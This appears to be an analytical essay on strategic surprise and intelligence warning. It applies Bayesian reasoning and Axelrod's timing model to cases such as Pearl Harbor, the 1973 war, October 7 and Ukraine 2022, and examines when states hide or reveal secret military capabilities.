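Two officials who read the same two reports can reasonably reach estimates of 2% and 74% because they started with different beliefs. Betts's argument is mostly about those starting beliefs. Handel's point about volume also fits, because a thousand reports with ratios close to one would barely change anyone's estimate. Dahl's precise intelligence belongs in the last column, where a single report changes the estimate more than two vague ones do.

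The two indicators have to be independent. Grabo warns of false confirmation, when reports that seem to come from separate sources actually come from the same source. If the second report only repeats the first, the correct estimate stays at 9%.

A threat can be worth acting on even when it is improbable. If a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20, it is worth taking at any probability above 5%, so the 9% from a single indicator would be enough. Grabo thinks that if analysts had put the chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor at even 10% in early December 1941, the US Navy would probably have dispersed its fleet. She recommends Bayes' rule because analysts who use it have to weigh each item of evidence, including those they would prefer to ignore. But she doesn't want them to present the worst case every time, since leaders would soon stop listening.

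### Pearl Harbor, 1941

American officials had thought about an attack on Hawaii well before it came. In January 1941 the ambassador in Tokyo passed on a rumour that Japan was planning one, but naval intelligence did not believe it. In March the two officers responsible for air defence there, Major General Martin and Rear Admiral Bellinger, wrote that a fast raiding force might arrive without warning from intelligence. In October codebreakers in Washington translated a message from Tokyo asking its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay in Pearl Harbor. Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and Washington did not send the message to the commanders in Hawaii.

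*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) reconstructs what American analysts knew in the last days before Pearl Harbor. On 26 November the naval district in the Philippines reported that, on its best indications, the Japanese carriers were still in home waters. Army and navy intelligence in Washington treated this as certain. The carriers had gathered in a remote bay in the Kuril Islands and were leaving for Hawaii at about that time. From 27 November the Americans intercepted no radio signals that they could attribute to the carriers, and their analysts repeatedly reported no sign that the fleet had moved.

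Radio silence was poor evidence that the Japanese carriers were in port. Blum and Paté-Cornell put the chance of hearing nothing at 80% for both a fleet at home and one far out in the Pacific, so the silence should not have made anyone favor the first possibility over the second. It was mainly evidence that the fleet was not at the Japanese-held islands further south, where American analysts expected a lot of radio traffic and the chance of silence in the model is 20%.

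Washington sent its Pacific commanders a war warning on 27 November. It listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Malay Peninsula and Borneo as likely targets, but not Hawaii. The army commander in Hawaii, who had received a separate message, prepared against sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together. Just after 7 a.m. on 7 December, a radar crew on Oahu saw a large formation approaching. The officer they telephoned assumed it was a flight of American bombers due that morning, and the first bombs fell less than an hour later.

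By the end of November, American leaders had accepted that war was close, but not that it might begin in Hawaii. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, the evidence then available gives an 85.5% chance that the carriers' next target was Manila Bay and a 9.5% chance that it was Oahu, up from 6.2%. The Oahu figure is almost the same as Grabo's 10%. Under the model's assumption that a useful response needed two days' notice, the radar sighting came much too late.

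These figures should not carry much weight. Blum and Paté-Cornell chose the probabilities themselves, loosely following documents of the time, and they say only their own sense of history supports the costs they assigned. They set the cost of an alert at one hundred-thousandth of the loss from a successful attack, which makes almost any suspicion worth acting on. Real alerts disrupted training and tired the crews, and nobody in 1941 seems to have written down how to weigh those effects against the risk of a surprise attack.

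Grabo thinks the Pearl Harbor disaster could have been avoided if commanders had made full use of the available reconnaissance aircraft to look for the Japanese force. That may be too confident, because Hawaii had too few long-range aircraft to search every direction for weeks. Still, her example shows how beliefs can affect intelligence collection. The commanders did not send out more aircraft because they did not expect to find anything.

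### The Arab-Israeli war of 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights. Israeli military intelligence had believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight alone. Egypt had also held so many exercises near the canal that another one looked normal.

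Israel had good warnings of the 1973 war. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan secretly told the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian forces were in position to attack. In the first days of October the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. Late on 5 October Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian insider working for Israel, told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that the war would begin the next day. That message persuaded the government, but it left only about ten hours before the attack. Most Israeli soldiers were reservists, who needed a day or more to reach the front.

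The United States was also surprised. Batchelder's *Combating Surprise* quotes the American post-mortem, which described US analysis as "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong". According to Betts, the failure came largely from disregarding warning signs because they contradicted finished reports that played down the chance of war.

A false alarm in May 1973 had made things worse. Betts notes that the Israeli command thought an attack more likely then than it did in October. When none came, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility. Handel told Betts that Elazar complained he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and so could not sway his colleagues when he was right.

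Egypt's missiles caused a separate surprise that lasted longer. Egyptian infantry carried the Sagger, a Soviet anti-tank missile steered by wire, and the SA-6, a mobile anti-aircraft missile, protected them from the Israeli air force. Israeli intelligence knew that Egypt had both, but few Israeli commanders had understood what would happen when infantry used Saggers in large numbers, or how poorly their aircraft's jamming equipment would work against the SA-6. An Israeli tank counter-attack near the canal failed badly on 8 October. Israel lost about 100 aircraft in the war, by most counts, many of them in the first few days.

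Handel counted cases like this one as technological surprise, in which the victim knows about a weapon but has no effective countermeasure ready. The surprise about the attack was over by the first afternoon, but the surprise about the missiles wore off over roughly ten days, as tank crews learned to work with artillery and infantry against the missile teams. Israeli troops who crossed the canal on the night of 15 October then overran anti-aircraft batteries from the ground.

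To estimate how long a weapon can still surprise an adversary, an analyst should therefore ask whether the adversary's leaders accept that the weapon exists, and whether their forces have changed their plans to allow for what it can do. By 1973, the answer to the first question had been yes for some time.

### The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023

*Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (Wirtz, 2024) collects what became public within a few months of Hamas's October 7 attack. Israeli intelligence reportedly obtained a Hamas plan for a large invasion, which it called "Jericho Wall", at least a year before the attack, but officers dismissed it as aspirational. In July 2023 an analyst reported that Hamas was training to carry out at least part of the plan, and soldiers watching the border reported rehearsals for breaching the fence. Egypt also reportedly gave a warning a few days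 before the attack, but the reports give no details of it.

Days before the attack, Israel's official assessment was that Hamas could break through the barrier in only a few places. On 7 October it broke through in about 30, and its fighters killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages. The army had left its border units at half strength for the holiday and the Sabbath, and it apparently had no plan for an attack on this scale. According to later Israeli accounts, officers noticed in the final hours that dozens of Israeli SIM cards had become active in Gaza. They discussed the signs overnight but did not put the border forces on full alert.

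Handel had argued that the greater the risk of an operation, "the less likely it seems and the less risky it becomes", a paradox that fits this case. A bold plan looks absurd to the stronger side, which then prepares less for it and so makes it easier to carry out. Wirtz argues that Israeli officers judged the balance of forces correctly but imagined Hamas facing an alert army, and did not ask what Hamas could achieve before the army arrived.

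The paradox also makes deception easier. Hamas discussed the raid only through couriers or secure landlines, while on channels it knew Israel was monitoring, its members talked about avoiding a new war. Many Israeli analysts already believed that Hamas now cared more about Gaza's economy than about fighting, so Hamas only had to confirm their view. *Strategic Surprise*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, likewise says that the prevailing political idea of Hamas played a significant part in the failure.

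This case is hard for Dahl's theory to explain. A captured plan is about as precise as intelligence gets, and it did not help. He could reply that it gave no date and that the leaders were not receptive, but then receptiveness explains most of the result. Betts's theory fits the case better. The case also shows how a precise plan can be weak evidence of an attack, because an organisation that writes ambitious plans it can't carry out will produce them whether or not an attack is coming. If Israeli officers thought Hamas was such an organisation, they would have given the plan a likelihood ratio close to one.

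### Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022

American intelligence noticed a new Russian build-up around Ukraine in the autumn of 2021. In November the CIA's director, William Burns, travelled to Moscow to warn the Kremlin against an invasion, and Washington began briefing its allies. By early December American officials were telling reporters that Russia might invade early in 2022 with as many as 175,000 troops. On 18 February 2022 President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. Russian forces crossed the border six days later.

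Many of the people Washington warned did not believe the warning. President Volodymyr Zelensky complained in late January that talk of imminent war was spreading panic. French officials thought an invasion would do Russia more harm than good. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to be evacuated by road. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that Russia disguised its preparations as exercises, which would have lowered the likelihood ratio of the troop movements, as described earlier.

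The sceptics had some reason to distrust the source. In 2002 the same intelligence agencies had judged that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and after the invasion of 2003 American forces found none. The United States also did not show its allies all the evidence behind its conclusion, because doing so could have exposed how it got that evidence. Wohlstetter had found that evidence was withheld for the same reason within a single government.

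In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) proposes judging a warning separately on its analysis, its communication and decision-makers' willingness to accept it. She describes the invasion as a surprise only "to some actors". By her criteria, the American warning did well on analysis and fairly well on communication, but its acceptance varied between governments. An estimate of how long a surprise lasts therefore has to specify which decision-makers must accept the warning, especially if the adversary is an alliance that has to act together.

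In hindsight, the French seem to have been right that an invasion would be a mistake for Russia, but they wrongly assumed that Putin would see it the same way. Grabo calls this mirror-imaging, the assumption that foreign leaders will reason as we would. Washington identified Russia's intention but misjudged the strength of both armies, and many officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. Langan Riekhof and Lin observe that most outsiders underestimated how well Ukraine had prepared since 2014.

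### False alarms

A good indicator can produce mostly false alarms if the threat is rare. If 2 of 100 scares are real, the indicator that appears in half of real cases and 10% of harmless ones will go off for one real threat and about ten harmless scares. A leader who counts ten false alarms out of eleven may decide that the indicator is worthless, although that is the expected result for an indicator five times as likely to appear in a real case as in a harmless one. If he then treats this ratio as two instead of five, the next alarm will raise his estimate of the chance of a real threat from 2% to 4%, when it should raise it to 9%.

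This seems close to what happened to Elazar after May 1973. It also happened to the Dutch and French in the first winter of the Second World War. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack in the west, often at the last minute. An informant in German military intelligence gave the Dutch attaché in Berlin several of the dates, each correct at the time. According to Grabo, these seemingly false warnings led both countries to disbelieve the last one, and neither alerted its forces before the attack of 10 May 1940.

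An alarm can also prevent the event it predicts. Betts cites the historian Avi Shlaim's point that an attacker may call off an operation because it has lost surprise, which makes the correct forecast look wrong and discredits the people who made it. The owner of a concealed capability can exploit this without faking anything. If the owner prepares a test and cancels it, perhaps more than once, the adversary learns to ignore the preparations.

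Someone who dismisses every warning can therefore seem to have good judgment for a long time. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who denied every year from 1903 to 1950 that war was coming. "I was only wrong twice", he reputedly said. His forecasts were right about 96% of the time but missed both world wars.

### Hindsight, and the attacks that failed

A serious objection to most of the literature described so far is that its writers know how the story ended, so they can pick the true signals out of the archive, and that they mostly study disasters. Ikani finds that the field still concentrates on isolated failures and rarely defines success. Grabo points out that a disaster averted attracts little attention, but she may be generalizing from failures herself when she writes that the minority has more often than not been right. In a warning failure, the majority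 was wrong by definition. Judging whether dissenters deserve more trust in general would also require counting those who predicted attacks that never came.

Dahl's answer was to include the successes. His main military comparison is between Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later. American codebreakers in Hawaii worked out that Japan's next target was Midway, a small atoll in the central Pacific. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, believed them and sent his carriers to wait nearby, and they sank four Japanese carriers. According to a review published by Air University, Dahl concluded that information was available, analysed and presented in both cases, and that the major difference was the commanders. Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025) similarly argues that the analysts knew exactly who needed the warning, and that the recipient knew it was his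 job to respond.

Midway was a success, but the comparison with Pearl Harbor is uneven. By June 1942 Nimitz already believed that Japan might attack American bases and needed only the place and date, while his predecessor would have had to accept a new kind of danger. The codebreakers could also read much more of the Japanese naval code than in 1941. Midway supports Dahl's claim about precise intelligence, and it suggests that a recent disaster makes leaders more receptive. It is weaker evidence about a country at peace looking for a capability it does not expect.

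A reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly notes that Dahl recognises both the Israeli and the American intelligence failure in 1973 but analyses only the American one. The reviewer says that examining how receptive Israel's leaders were could have strengthened his argument, and suggests Cuba as a more relevant case. Cuba does support Dahl's argument. McCone persuaded few people in two months with his inference that missiles were hidden there, but the president was persuaded in a morning once he had photographs. Dahl's theory needs a way to measure receptiveness before the outcome is known. Otherwise it is too easy to decide afterwards that only the leaders who acted were receptive.

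The evidence favors Dahl's argument about collection and Betts's argument about delay. Precise evidence can end disbelief quickly, as it did over Cuba, but leaders can keep rejecting it for a year or more when it contradicts their view of the adversary.

### Adding an acceptance delay

The acceptance delay is the time between when the adversary first has evidence strong enough to act on and when its leaders decide to act. The table gives rough values for the cases covered so far.

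| Who had to accept | Strong evidence available | Acceptance | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US commanders, that Hawaii was a target | 27 November 1941 at the latest | The attack, 7 December | At least 10 days |
| Israeli government, 1973 | 25 September | 6 October | 11 days |
| President Kennedy, Cuba | 20–21 September 1962 | 16 October | About 25 days |
| Doubtful European allies, Ukraine | November 2021 | The invasion, 24 February 2022 | About 3 months |
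| Israeli leaders, 2023 | At least a year before | The attack, 7 October | A year or more |
| Stalin, the American bomb | September 1941 | Late 1942 or early 1943 | 12 to 18 months |

The median delay is about two months. The starting dates are debatable because hindsight distorts judgments about when the evidence became strong enough. Most of the cases are famous failures, so their delays are longer than usual. But three of the delays ended only because the attack came, and the leaders might otherwise have gone on doubting for longer. There may be no such event to end doubts about a concealed capability, so the two longest delays are probably the best guide to a programme that runs for years in peacetime.

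A reasonable starting range is one month to 18 months. Four circumstances point to the lower end:

- The adversary is at war or has recently suffered a surprise.
- The evidence is a photograph or something else that a leader can judge personally.
- The first precaution is cheap and easy to reverse.
- The official who receives the warning has the power to act on it.

The delay is likely to be long if accepting the evidence would mean abandoning an important policy, if the capability seems beyond the owner's skill or nerve, or if the same analysts recently raised a false alarm.

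Bayes' rule gives a check on the figure. Suppose a leader starts at 2% and will act at 30%, and a new independent indicator arrives every four months. If each indicator has a likelihood ratio of five, the second is enough to make him act, four months after the first. If deception has lowered the ratio to two, he needs five indicators, and the delay grows to 16 months. These numbers are invented, but an analyst can usually make a rough estimate of what a particular leader already believes and how often new evidence arrives.

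An analyst can include the delay in the survival formula by subtracting it from the elapsed time. With the total rate of 0.22 a year used earlier, identification takes 3.2 years at the median, and the secret has a 33% chance of lasting five years. With an acceptance delay of one year, the chance that the leaders still don't believe in the capability after five years is exp(−0.22 × 4), or 41%, and the median becomes 4.2 years. An analyst who can't choose between a delay of one month and one of 18 months can average the results for each, 34% and 46%, to get 40%.

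The delay makes the most difference for capabilities that are easy to see. At an identification rate of 0.45 a year, which suits a large building that the adversary watches regularly, the median time to identification is 1.5 years. An extra year of disbelief then lengthens the surprise by two-thirds. For a secret with a median of 14 years, the same year adds about 7%.

If the adversary has no countermeasure ready, it still needs time to develop one after acceptance. Some of that work may already be under way for other reasons, as with the American preparations for quieter Soviet submarines, so the analyst should count only the time needed to finish it.

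The delay applies only to an estimate that ends at identification. Several dates in the historical sample already include some of the time spent in disbelief. For example, the sample dates Soviet identification of the American bomb to the start of Stalin's own programme, so adding another 12 months would count the same hesitation twice.

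## Step five: the owner's choice to wait, use or reveal

The estimate so far covers how long the adversary will take to discover the secret and believe the evidence, but the owner can also end the surprise by using the capability or announcing it. Japan learned of the atomic bomb when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima, Hezbollah learned that its pagers contained explosives when they blew up, and the Pentagon unveiled the F-117. An analyst therefore also has to consider what would lead the owner to use or reveal the capability.

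### Saving a surprise for high stakes

The political scientist Robert Axelrod saw that double agents, cracked codes, spies and new weapons all pose the same problem. Using one for surprise usually risks revealing it, so the owner has to decide whether today's occasion is important enough or a better one is likely to come. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) illustrates the choice with a dice game. His figures fit a game in which the player pays $3.50 for each roll and can stop at any time to collect $3 for each spot showing. Stopping at the first roll is worth $7 on average. The best policy is to wait for a three or more, which is worth $8.25 on average. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, because the rolls cost an average of $21 and the prize is $18.

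An adversary facing such an owner mostly sees how the owner behaves when little is at stake. Axelrod warns that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes become large. He also disputes the argument that openness is ending surprise, suggesting that better observation technology could increase the potential for it. Leaders could come to trust a source that has been right in a hundred minor cases, and the owner could then manipulate that source in an important one.

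### A rule for when to act

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, developed the idea into a model for cyberattacks, though nothing in the mathematics is specific to computers. It uses five quantities:

- The stake, s, is what the owner would gain by using the capability this year. The owner knows this year's stake but only the odds for later years.
- Persistence, P, is the chance that the capability still works next year if the owner leaves it unused.
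- Stealth, S, is the chance that it still works next year if the owner uses it now. (The term has nothing to do with radar here.)
- The discount, w, is what a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today.
- The value, V, is what the capability is worth to an owner who times its use well.

An owner who acts now gains s and keeps a chance S of having the capability next year, which is worth wSV today. Waiting gains nothing this year but leaves a future worth wPV. Acting is better when s + wSV is greater than wPV, so the rule is to use the capability when

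s > w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the future value that the owner puts at risk by acting. To apply the rule, the owner needs V, which itself depends on how high a stake the owner waits for. If q is the yearly chance of a stake that high, and G is the average stake on those occasions, then

V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)]

Suppose a six-sided die sets the stake each year, w is 0.9 and S is 0.2. The table gives each policy's value at two levels of persistence.

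| The owner acts on | Value if P = 0.8 | Value if P = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Any roll | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| 2 or more | 4.57 | 4.71 |
| 3 or more | **4.69** | 5.04 |
| 4 or more | 4.55 | **5.18** |
| 5 or more | 3.99 | 4.95 |
| 6 only | 2.70 | 3.88 |

At a persistence of 0.8, the rule gives 0.9 × 0.6 × 4.69, or 2.53, so the owner should act on a three or more. At 0.95, it gives 0.9 × 0.75 × 5.18, or 3.50, so the owner should wait for a four. These persistence levels match the hazard rates of 0.22 and 0.05 a year used earlier.

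Persistence and stealth both benefit the owner, but persistence is a reason to wait, because the secret will keep, while stealth is a reason to use the capability often, because the secret will survive use. Britain read Enigma messages for years partly because it hid the source of its knowledge, for example by sending a reconnaissance aircraft to "find" a convoy before attacking it. This made the codebreaking stealthier, so Britain could risk acting on more messages.

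The owner should also be more patient if rare events matter far more than ordinary ones. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner does best at a persistence of 0.8 to wait for 16 or more. The chance of use in any year then falls from two-thirds to one-third.

With the ordinary die and a persistence of 0.8, the owner acts before losing the secret in 91% of cases. If an occasion worth acting on has only a 5% chance of arising each year, the figure falls to 21%. Raising the persistence to 0.95, with the same 5% chance, brings it to 51%. A capability meant only for a major war is therefore likely to be discovered before the owner acts, unless the secret is durable.

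### How well the model fits real cases

Stuxnet was a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. It relied on four unknown software flaws, so fixing any one of them could have weakened it. RAND found that such flaws last 6.9 years on average, which implies only about a 56% chance that all four last another year. The worm was also hard to notice, because it made centrifuges speed up in short bursts while the control panel showed nothing unusual. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that low persistence, good stealth and high stakes all favoured early use. The worm stayed hidden for 17 months and disabled about 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges.

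Axelrod and Iliev's example of bad timing is China's embargo on rare earths, metals that electronics and car makers need. China cut off exports in September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler. It controlled 97% of world exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Axelrod and Iliev think China wasted a lasting advantage on a minor dispute, because other countries then invested in their own production and China could no longer coerce them in the same way. That conclusion now seems wrong. In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China restricted exports of several rare earths, and some foreign carmakers soon halted production for lack of magnets. Other countries had known about their dependence on China for fifteen years, but building mines and refineries elsewhere was slow and expensive.

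The model is easier to use for advice than for prediction. Axelrod and Iliev explain China's frequent low-stakes computer espionage by suggesting that China expected its tools to have low persistence, or high stealth against some targets. An analyst who can choose such values after the fact can explain almost any timing. The model also treats the stakes as outside the owner's control, but a state that can start a war partly chooses its stakes.

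An owner who expects to lose a secret soon has little reason to save it. If persistence in the example falls to 0.3, the owner should act on any roll. Press reports say that Israel detonated Hezbollah's pagers when it did because it feared that Hezbollah was about to discover the explosives. An adversary may therefore provoke the attack it is trying to prevent if it lets the owner see that it is close to discovering the secret.

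### Secrecy against deterrence

A weapon can't deter an adversary that doesn't know about it. George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, said, "There's no deterrence in a black program", meaning a secret one. The Soviet Union built Perimetr to launch a nuclear retaliation if Soviet leaders had been killed, but for some time told nobody that the system existed.

If the owner announces a capability, the adversary may not believe a bare claim, and a convincing demonstration may show it what to fix. This problem is worst for capabilities that may stop working once the adversary understands them, which *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls clandestine. For example, a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw may fail once the enemy has read about it, while a tank would still work. In 2016 Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defence, described the Pentagon's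 policy as "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage," which leaves open which capabilities belong in each group.

Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal*, propose that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it and if they doubt that the adversary can respond effectively. Both conditions follow from the timing model, because an owner with a substitute loses less when the capability stops working, and the capability keeps working for longer against a slow adversary.

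The United States made opposite choices in two cases from the 1980s. According to East German intelligence sources, it developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. Washington kept the programme secret because it had no obvious substitute and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Moscow gave a false account. The Reagan administration then released intercepted Soviet air-defence radio traffic, revealing that it could listen to those communications. Green and Long explain that this ability was useful but hardly unique, and that the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

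### American tracking of Soviet submarines

Green and Long's main historical case is the American effort to follow Soviet submarines carrying ballistic missiles. Holmes (2020) explains in *Article Review 145* that the first of these missiles had short ranges, so the submarines had to come fairly close to American shores. The submarines were also noisy, and by the 1960s the US Navy was tracking them very successfully, partly with microphones on the seabed. The Navy kept this secret because it feared the Soviets would build quieter submarines, as the theory predicts for a capability that is hard to replace and possible to counter.

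John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union in late 1967 or early 1968. He later recruited others and continued until his arrest in 1985. Soviet intelligence could use the keys to read naval messages and learn how well the Americans were tracking Soviet submarines. Green and Long write that the Soviet reaction confirmed the navy's fears, and that the United States needed years to recover part of its tracking ability.

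From the early 1970s the Soviet Union responded with new submarines whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. The navy kept them in "bastions", areas that its own ships and aircraft could defend. A 1985 U.S. Naval Institute article gives the success of Western anti-submarine warfare and changes in the American strategic threat as the two likely reasons for the new types and deployments. The Soviet Union also responded by making its submarines quieter, but this took longer. Cote's history of submarine warfare dates the first truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s.

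The bastions came about 5 years after Walker's first sale, and the quiet submarines about 17 years after it. However, design work on the longer-range missiles had apparently begun before that sale, so his information can at most have affected how the Soviets used them. The Soviets would also have wanted quieter submarines without his help. Still, they knew about the weakness for much of that time and could not remove it.

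In the mid-1980s the US Navy published a strategy that included hunting Soviet missile submarines in a war. By then, the Navy gained little by staying silent about its general ability to do this. Publishing the strategy might also lead the Soviet navy to keep more of its fleet at home to guard them.

### Copying, and ways to reveal only part of a capability

Green and Long's tests concern whether the adversary can defend itself. In *Correspondence*, an exchange about the article, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss another risk, technological diffusion. A rival that learns of a capability may build its own, and so may other states. Revealing a capability could therefore be a mistake even if the adversary has no way to stop it. The first test could also give the wrong answer, because a technology that its owner can easily replace may also be easy for others to copy.

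One reply is that copying can count as part of the adversary's response, so the owner in the timing model can subtract the expected harm from being copied from the stake. With a persistence of 0.8 and an expected harm of 2, the owner in the earlier example should wait for a four instead of a three, and the capability's value falls from 4.69 to 2.73. But this only covers copying by the adversary. Copying by third states can cause harm for decades, and neither the model nor the two tests measures this harm well.

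An owner can reduce both risks by revealing what a capability does while hiding how it works. A navy could show that it can hit ships at a certain range, for instance, without disclosing how its missiles find them. Holmes recommends this approach and thinks Green and Long treat the choice too much as one between telling and not telling. But their 2017 article describes a similar case from the 1980s, when the United States let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft were effective while apparently feeding them false technical information. The CIA reported in 1988 that it had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft.

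The deception may have contributed little to that result, since aircraft that barely reflect radar waves are hard to counter even for an adversary who understands them well. Much of the public account also comes from one of the campaign's planners, who had an interest in believing it worked.

### Planned disclosure

Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* (2020) treats the timing of an announcement as a way to gain an advantage over an adversary. Hiding a capability delays the adversary's response, while revealing one can provoke the adversary into wasting money on a response. In a shorter article for War on the Rocks, he gives the example of the American bomber force, which exploited the Soviet military's emphasis on air defence. Mahnken also suggests revealing failed projects so that a rival spends money chasing or countering them.

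He would have the owner consider five things before deciding:

- how much the adversary would think the capability changes the military balance
- how the adversary's bureaucracy would react
- how quickly the adversary could counter it
- how much effort that would take
- how soon the owner could move on to something better

States also change their policy on revealing weapons. China long hid new weapons to avoid alarming others. But in 2015 it paraded two missiles, the anti-ship DF-21D and the intermediate-range DF-26, and in 2019 it showed several more. An outsider judging by China's earlier practice would have expected these to stay hidden longer.

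Scholars differ somewhat on when revealing works best. Mahnken prefers peacetime, because a new weapon is unlikely to override the political reasons for a conflict once a crisis has begun. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, identify three situations in which it may pay to reveal a secret capability during a crisis: as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risk in a contest of nerve, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield. The two views are compatible if the best time depends on the owner's aim, since revealing a capability early can influence what a rival builds, while revealing it in a crisis can still influence the rival's next moves. Axelrod's article also supports peacetime disclosure if the owner expects a long peace, because a secret with less time left every year may do more good by influencing the adversary's spending than by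 being kept for a war.

Waiting also has drawbacks, because secrecy requires guards, background checks and separate computer networks, and it limits training. In the 1860s the French army developed the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun, in such secrecy that soldiers had little chance to learn how to use it. The gun made almost no difference in the war against Prussia in 1870. Holmes argues that highly secret weapons in general may perform badly or fail if nobody practises with them under realistic conditions. These drawbacks eventually give the owner a reason to reveal the capability even without a crisis. Acknowledging the F-117, for example, allowed the Pentagon to train its pilots by day.

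### Window: a secret that both sides were afraid to use

The British delay in using Window shows how hard it is to weigh these drawbacks. Window was strips of metal foil that aircraft dropped in bundles. Each strip was about half the wavelength of the German radar, so a cloud of them filled its screen with false echoes. The British had it ready by about spring 1942 but held it back because the Germans could have copied it in a day and used it against British radar.

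German engineers had already tested the same idea, which they called Düppel. Hermann Göring, head of the German air force, reportedly restricted the work for fear the British would learn of it. Each side was therefore protecting a secret the other already had. The British were right that the Germans could use foil, but they mistakenly thought their own silence was preventing it.

The Royal Air Force first used Window in a raid on Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. It lost 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5%, compared with nearly 5% in its raids on the Ruhr that spring and early summer. The Germans soon sent up single-seat fighters to look for bombers by the light of searchlights and fires, and guided other fighters towards the bomber stream by radio commentary. In a raid on Berlin on 23 August, the British lost nearly 8% of their aircraft. Berlin was a longer and more dangerous flight than Hamburg,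 so comparing the two raids exaggerates the German recovery, but the drop in losses had clearly ended within about a month. By early 1944 many German night fighters also had a new radar on a longer wavelength, which the existing strips did not affect.

If the British had used Window in spring 1942 instead of July 1943, the Germans would also have started to respond earlier. The month of low losses would mostly have come sooner, when the British bomber force was smaller, so the delay can't be blamed for every bomber lost in between. By 1943 the Germans also had fewer bombers available to attack Britain, so they could do less harm by copying Window. The stronger argument against waiting is that Window went on disturbing the radar that aimed German anti-aircraft guns long after the night fighters had adapted, and the British gave up more than a year of that benefit.

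### Estimating the time to a countermeasure

The time from first use to an effective countermeasure depends on how long the adversary takes to work out what happened, find an answer and spread it through its forces. The analyst estimates these three times, adds them and subtracts the time saved by any work already done. Suppose an adversary needs one month to understand a new jamming device, six months to design a fix and twelve to install it in most of its aircraft. If it has already done four months of the design work, the total is 15 months.

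The past cases give a rough idea of the possible range.

| Capability | Clock starts | What ended most of the advantage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles | War of October 1973 | New Israeli tactics and ground attacks | About 10 days |
| Window, against night fighters | July 1943 | New German tactics | About 1 month |
| Window, against night-fighter radar | July 1943 | Radar on another wavelength | About 6 months |
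| V-2 | September 1944 | Allied armies drove the launchers out of range | Over 6 months |
| American submarine tracking | Exposure by Walker, 1967–68 | Truly quiet submarines | About 17 years |

Adversaries took days or weeks to respond with new tactics, months to respond with equipment already in development, and well over a decade to respond with a new generation of submarines. The analyst should therefore ask what kind of change the adversary would need to make. In wartime, a countermeasure may also work only temporarily. In July 1944 a German night fighter with the new radar landed in England by mistake, and the British soon had radar-jamming strips that worked against it.

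Working out what happened can take longest if the effect looks like an accident. The Stuxnet worm stayed hidden for 17 months, but Iran apparently repaired the damaged centrifuges within two months. An Iranian attack in 2012 that spread to 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco was obvious at once, and the company finished cleaning up within four days. Even after repairing the damage, defenders can be slow to prevent another attack, including when the fix is free. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that about 30% of published software flaws still had no patch after a month.

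The countermeasure time also gives a value for stealth in the timing model. With a persistence of 0.8 and a median countermeasure time of six months, stealth is 0.20, as in the die example. This means the capability has a 20% chance of still working a year after first use, and its value is 4.69. If the adversary needs two years to develop a countermeasure, stealth rises to 0.57 and the value to 7.31. Better secrecy helps much less, since raising persistence to 0.95 with a six-month countermeasure time increases the value only to 5.37.

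This result depends on how often the owner has a good reason to act. If a large stake comes up in only one year out of 20, the same improvement in secrecy raises the value by 73%, and the longer countermeasure time raises it by only 6%, because the secret has to survive until the occasion arrives. But the model draws a new stake every year, whereas a real war can keep the stakes high for several years. Once a war has begun, the countermeasure time largely determines how much the owner gains.

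The V-2 kept hitting London for months even though the British already understood it. But a secret jamming method that the enemy can defeat in a week is useful to its owner for only that week, no matter how many years it stayed hidden.

### Adding the owner to the estimate

The analyst can treat use and disclosure by the owner as two more ways the secret can end, both starting when the capability becomes usable. The rate for use is the yearly chance of an occasion important enough to justify it, multiplied by the chance that using the capability would give it away. The rate for disclosure depends on the owner's habits and on how much it needs to deter someone. If each rate is 0.05 a year, the total rises from the 0.22 used earlier to 0.32. The median lifetime then falls from 3.2 years to 2.2, and the chance of lasting five years falls from 33% to 20%.

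A constant rate is a poor guide when the owner has a timetable. A parade, a planned test or a weapon's entry into general service should go into the estimate as a separate risk in the year it is due. The rate for use should also rise sharply in a crisis, and again if the owner has reason to think the adversary is close to discovering the secret.

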